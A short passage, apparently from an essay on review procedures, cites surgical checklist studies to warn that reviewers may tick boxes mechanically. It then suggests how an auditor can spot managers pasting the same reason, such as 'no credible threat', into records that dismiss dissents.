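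Reviewers might still fill in the boxes and stop thinking, and surgeons' experience with checklists justifies some concern. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, Alex Haynes and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff adopted a short safety checklist. But when David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced checklists under a provincial policy, they found no significant fall in deaths. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but one plausible explanation is that many Ontario staff ticked the boxes without changing what they did.

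A company can reduce that risk by keeping the form short and leaving the reasons as free text. At 15 minutes each, the 42 full records would take about ten and a half hours. The auditor should look for reasons repeated word for word, since a manager who pastes "no credible threat" into every record has probably stopped reading the dissents.
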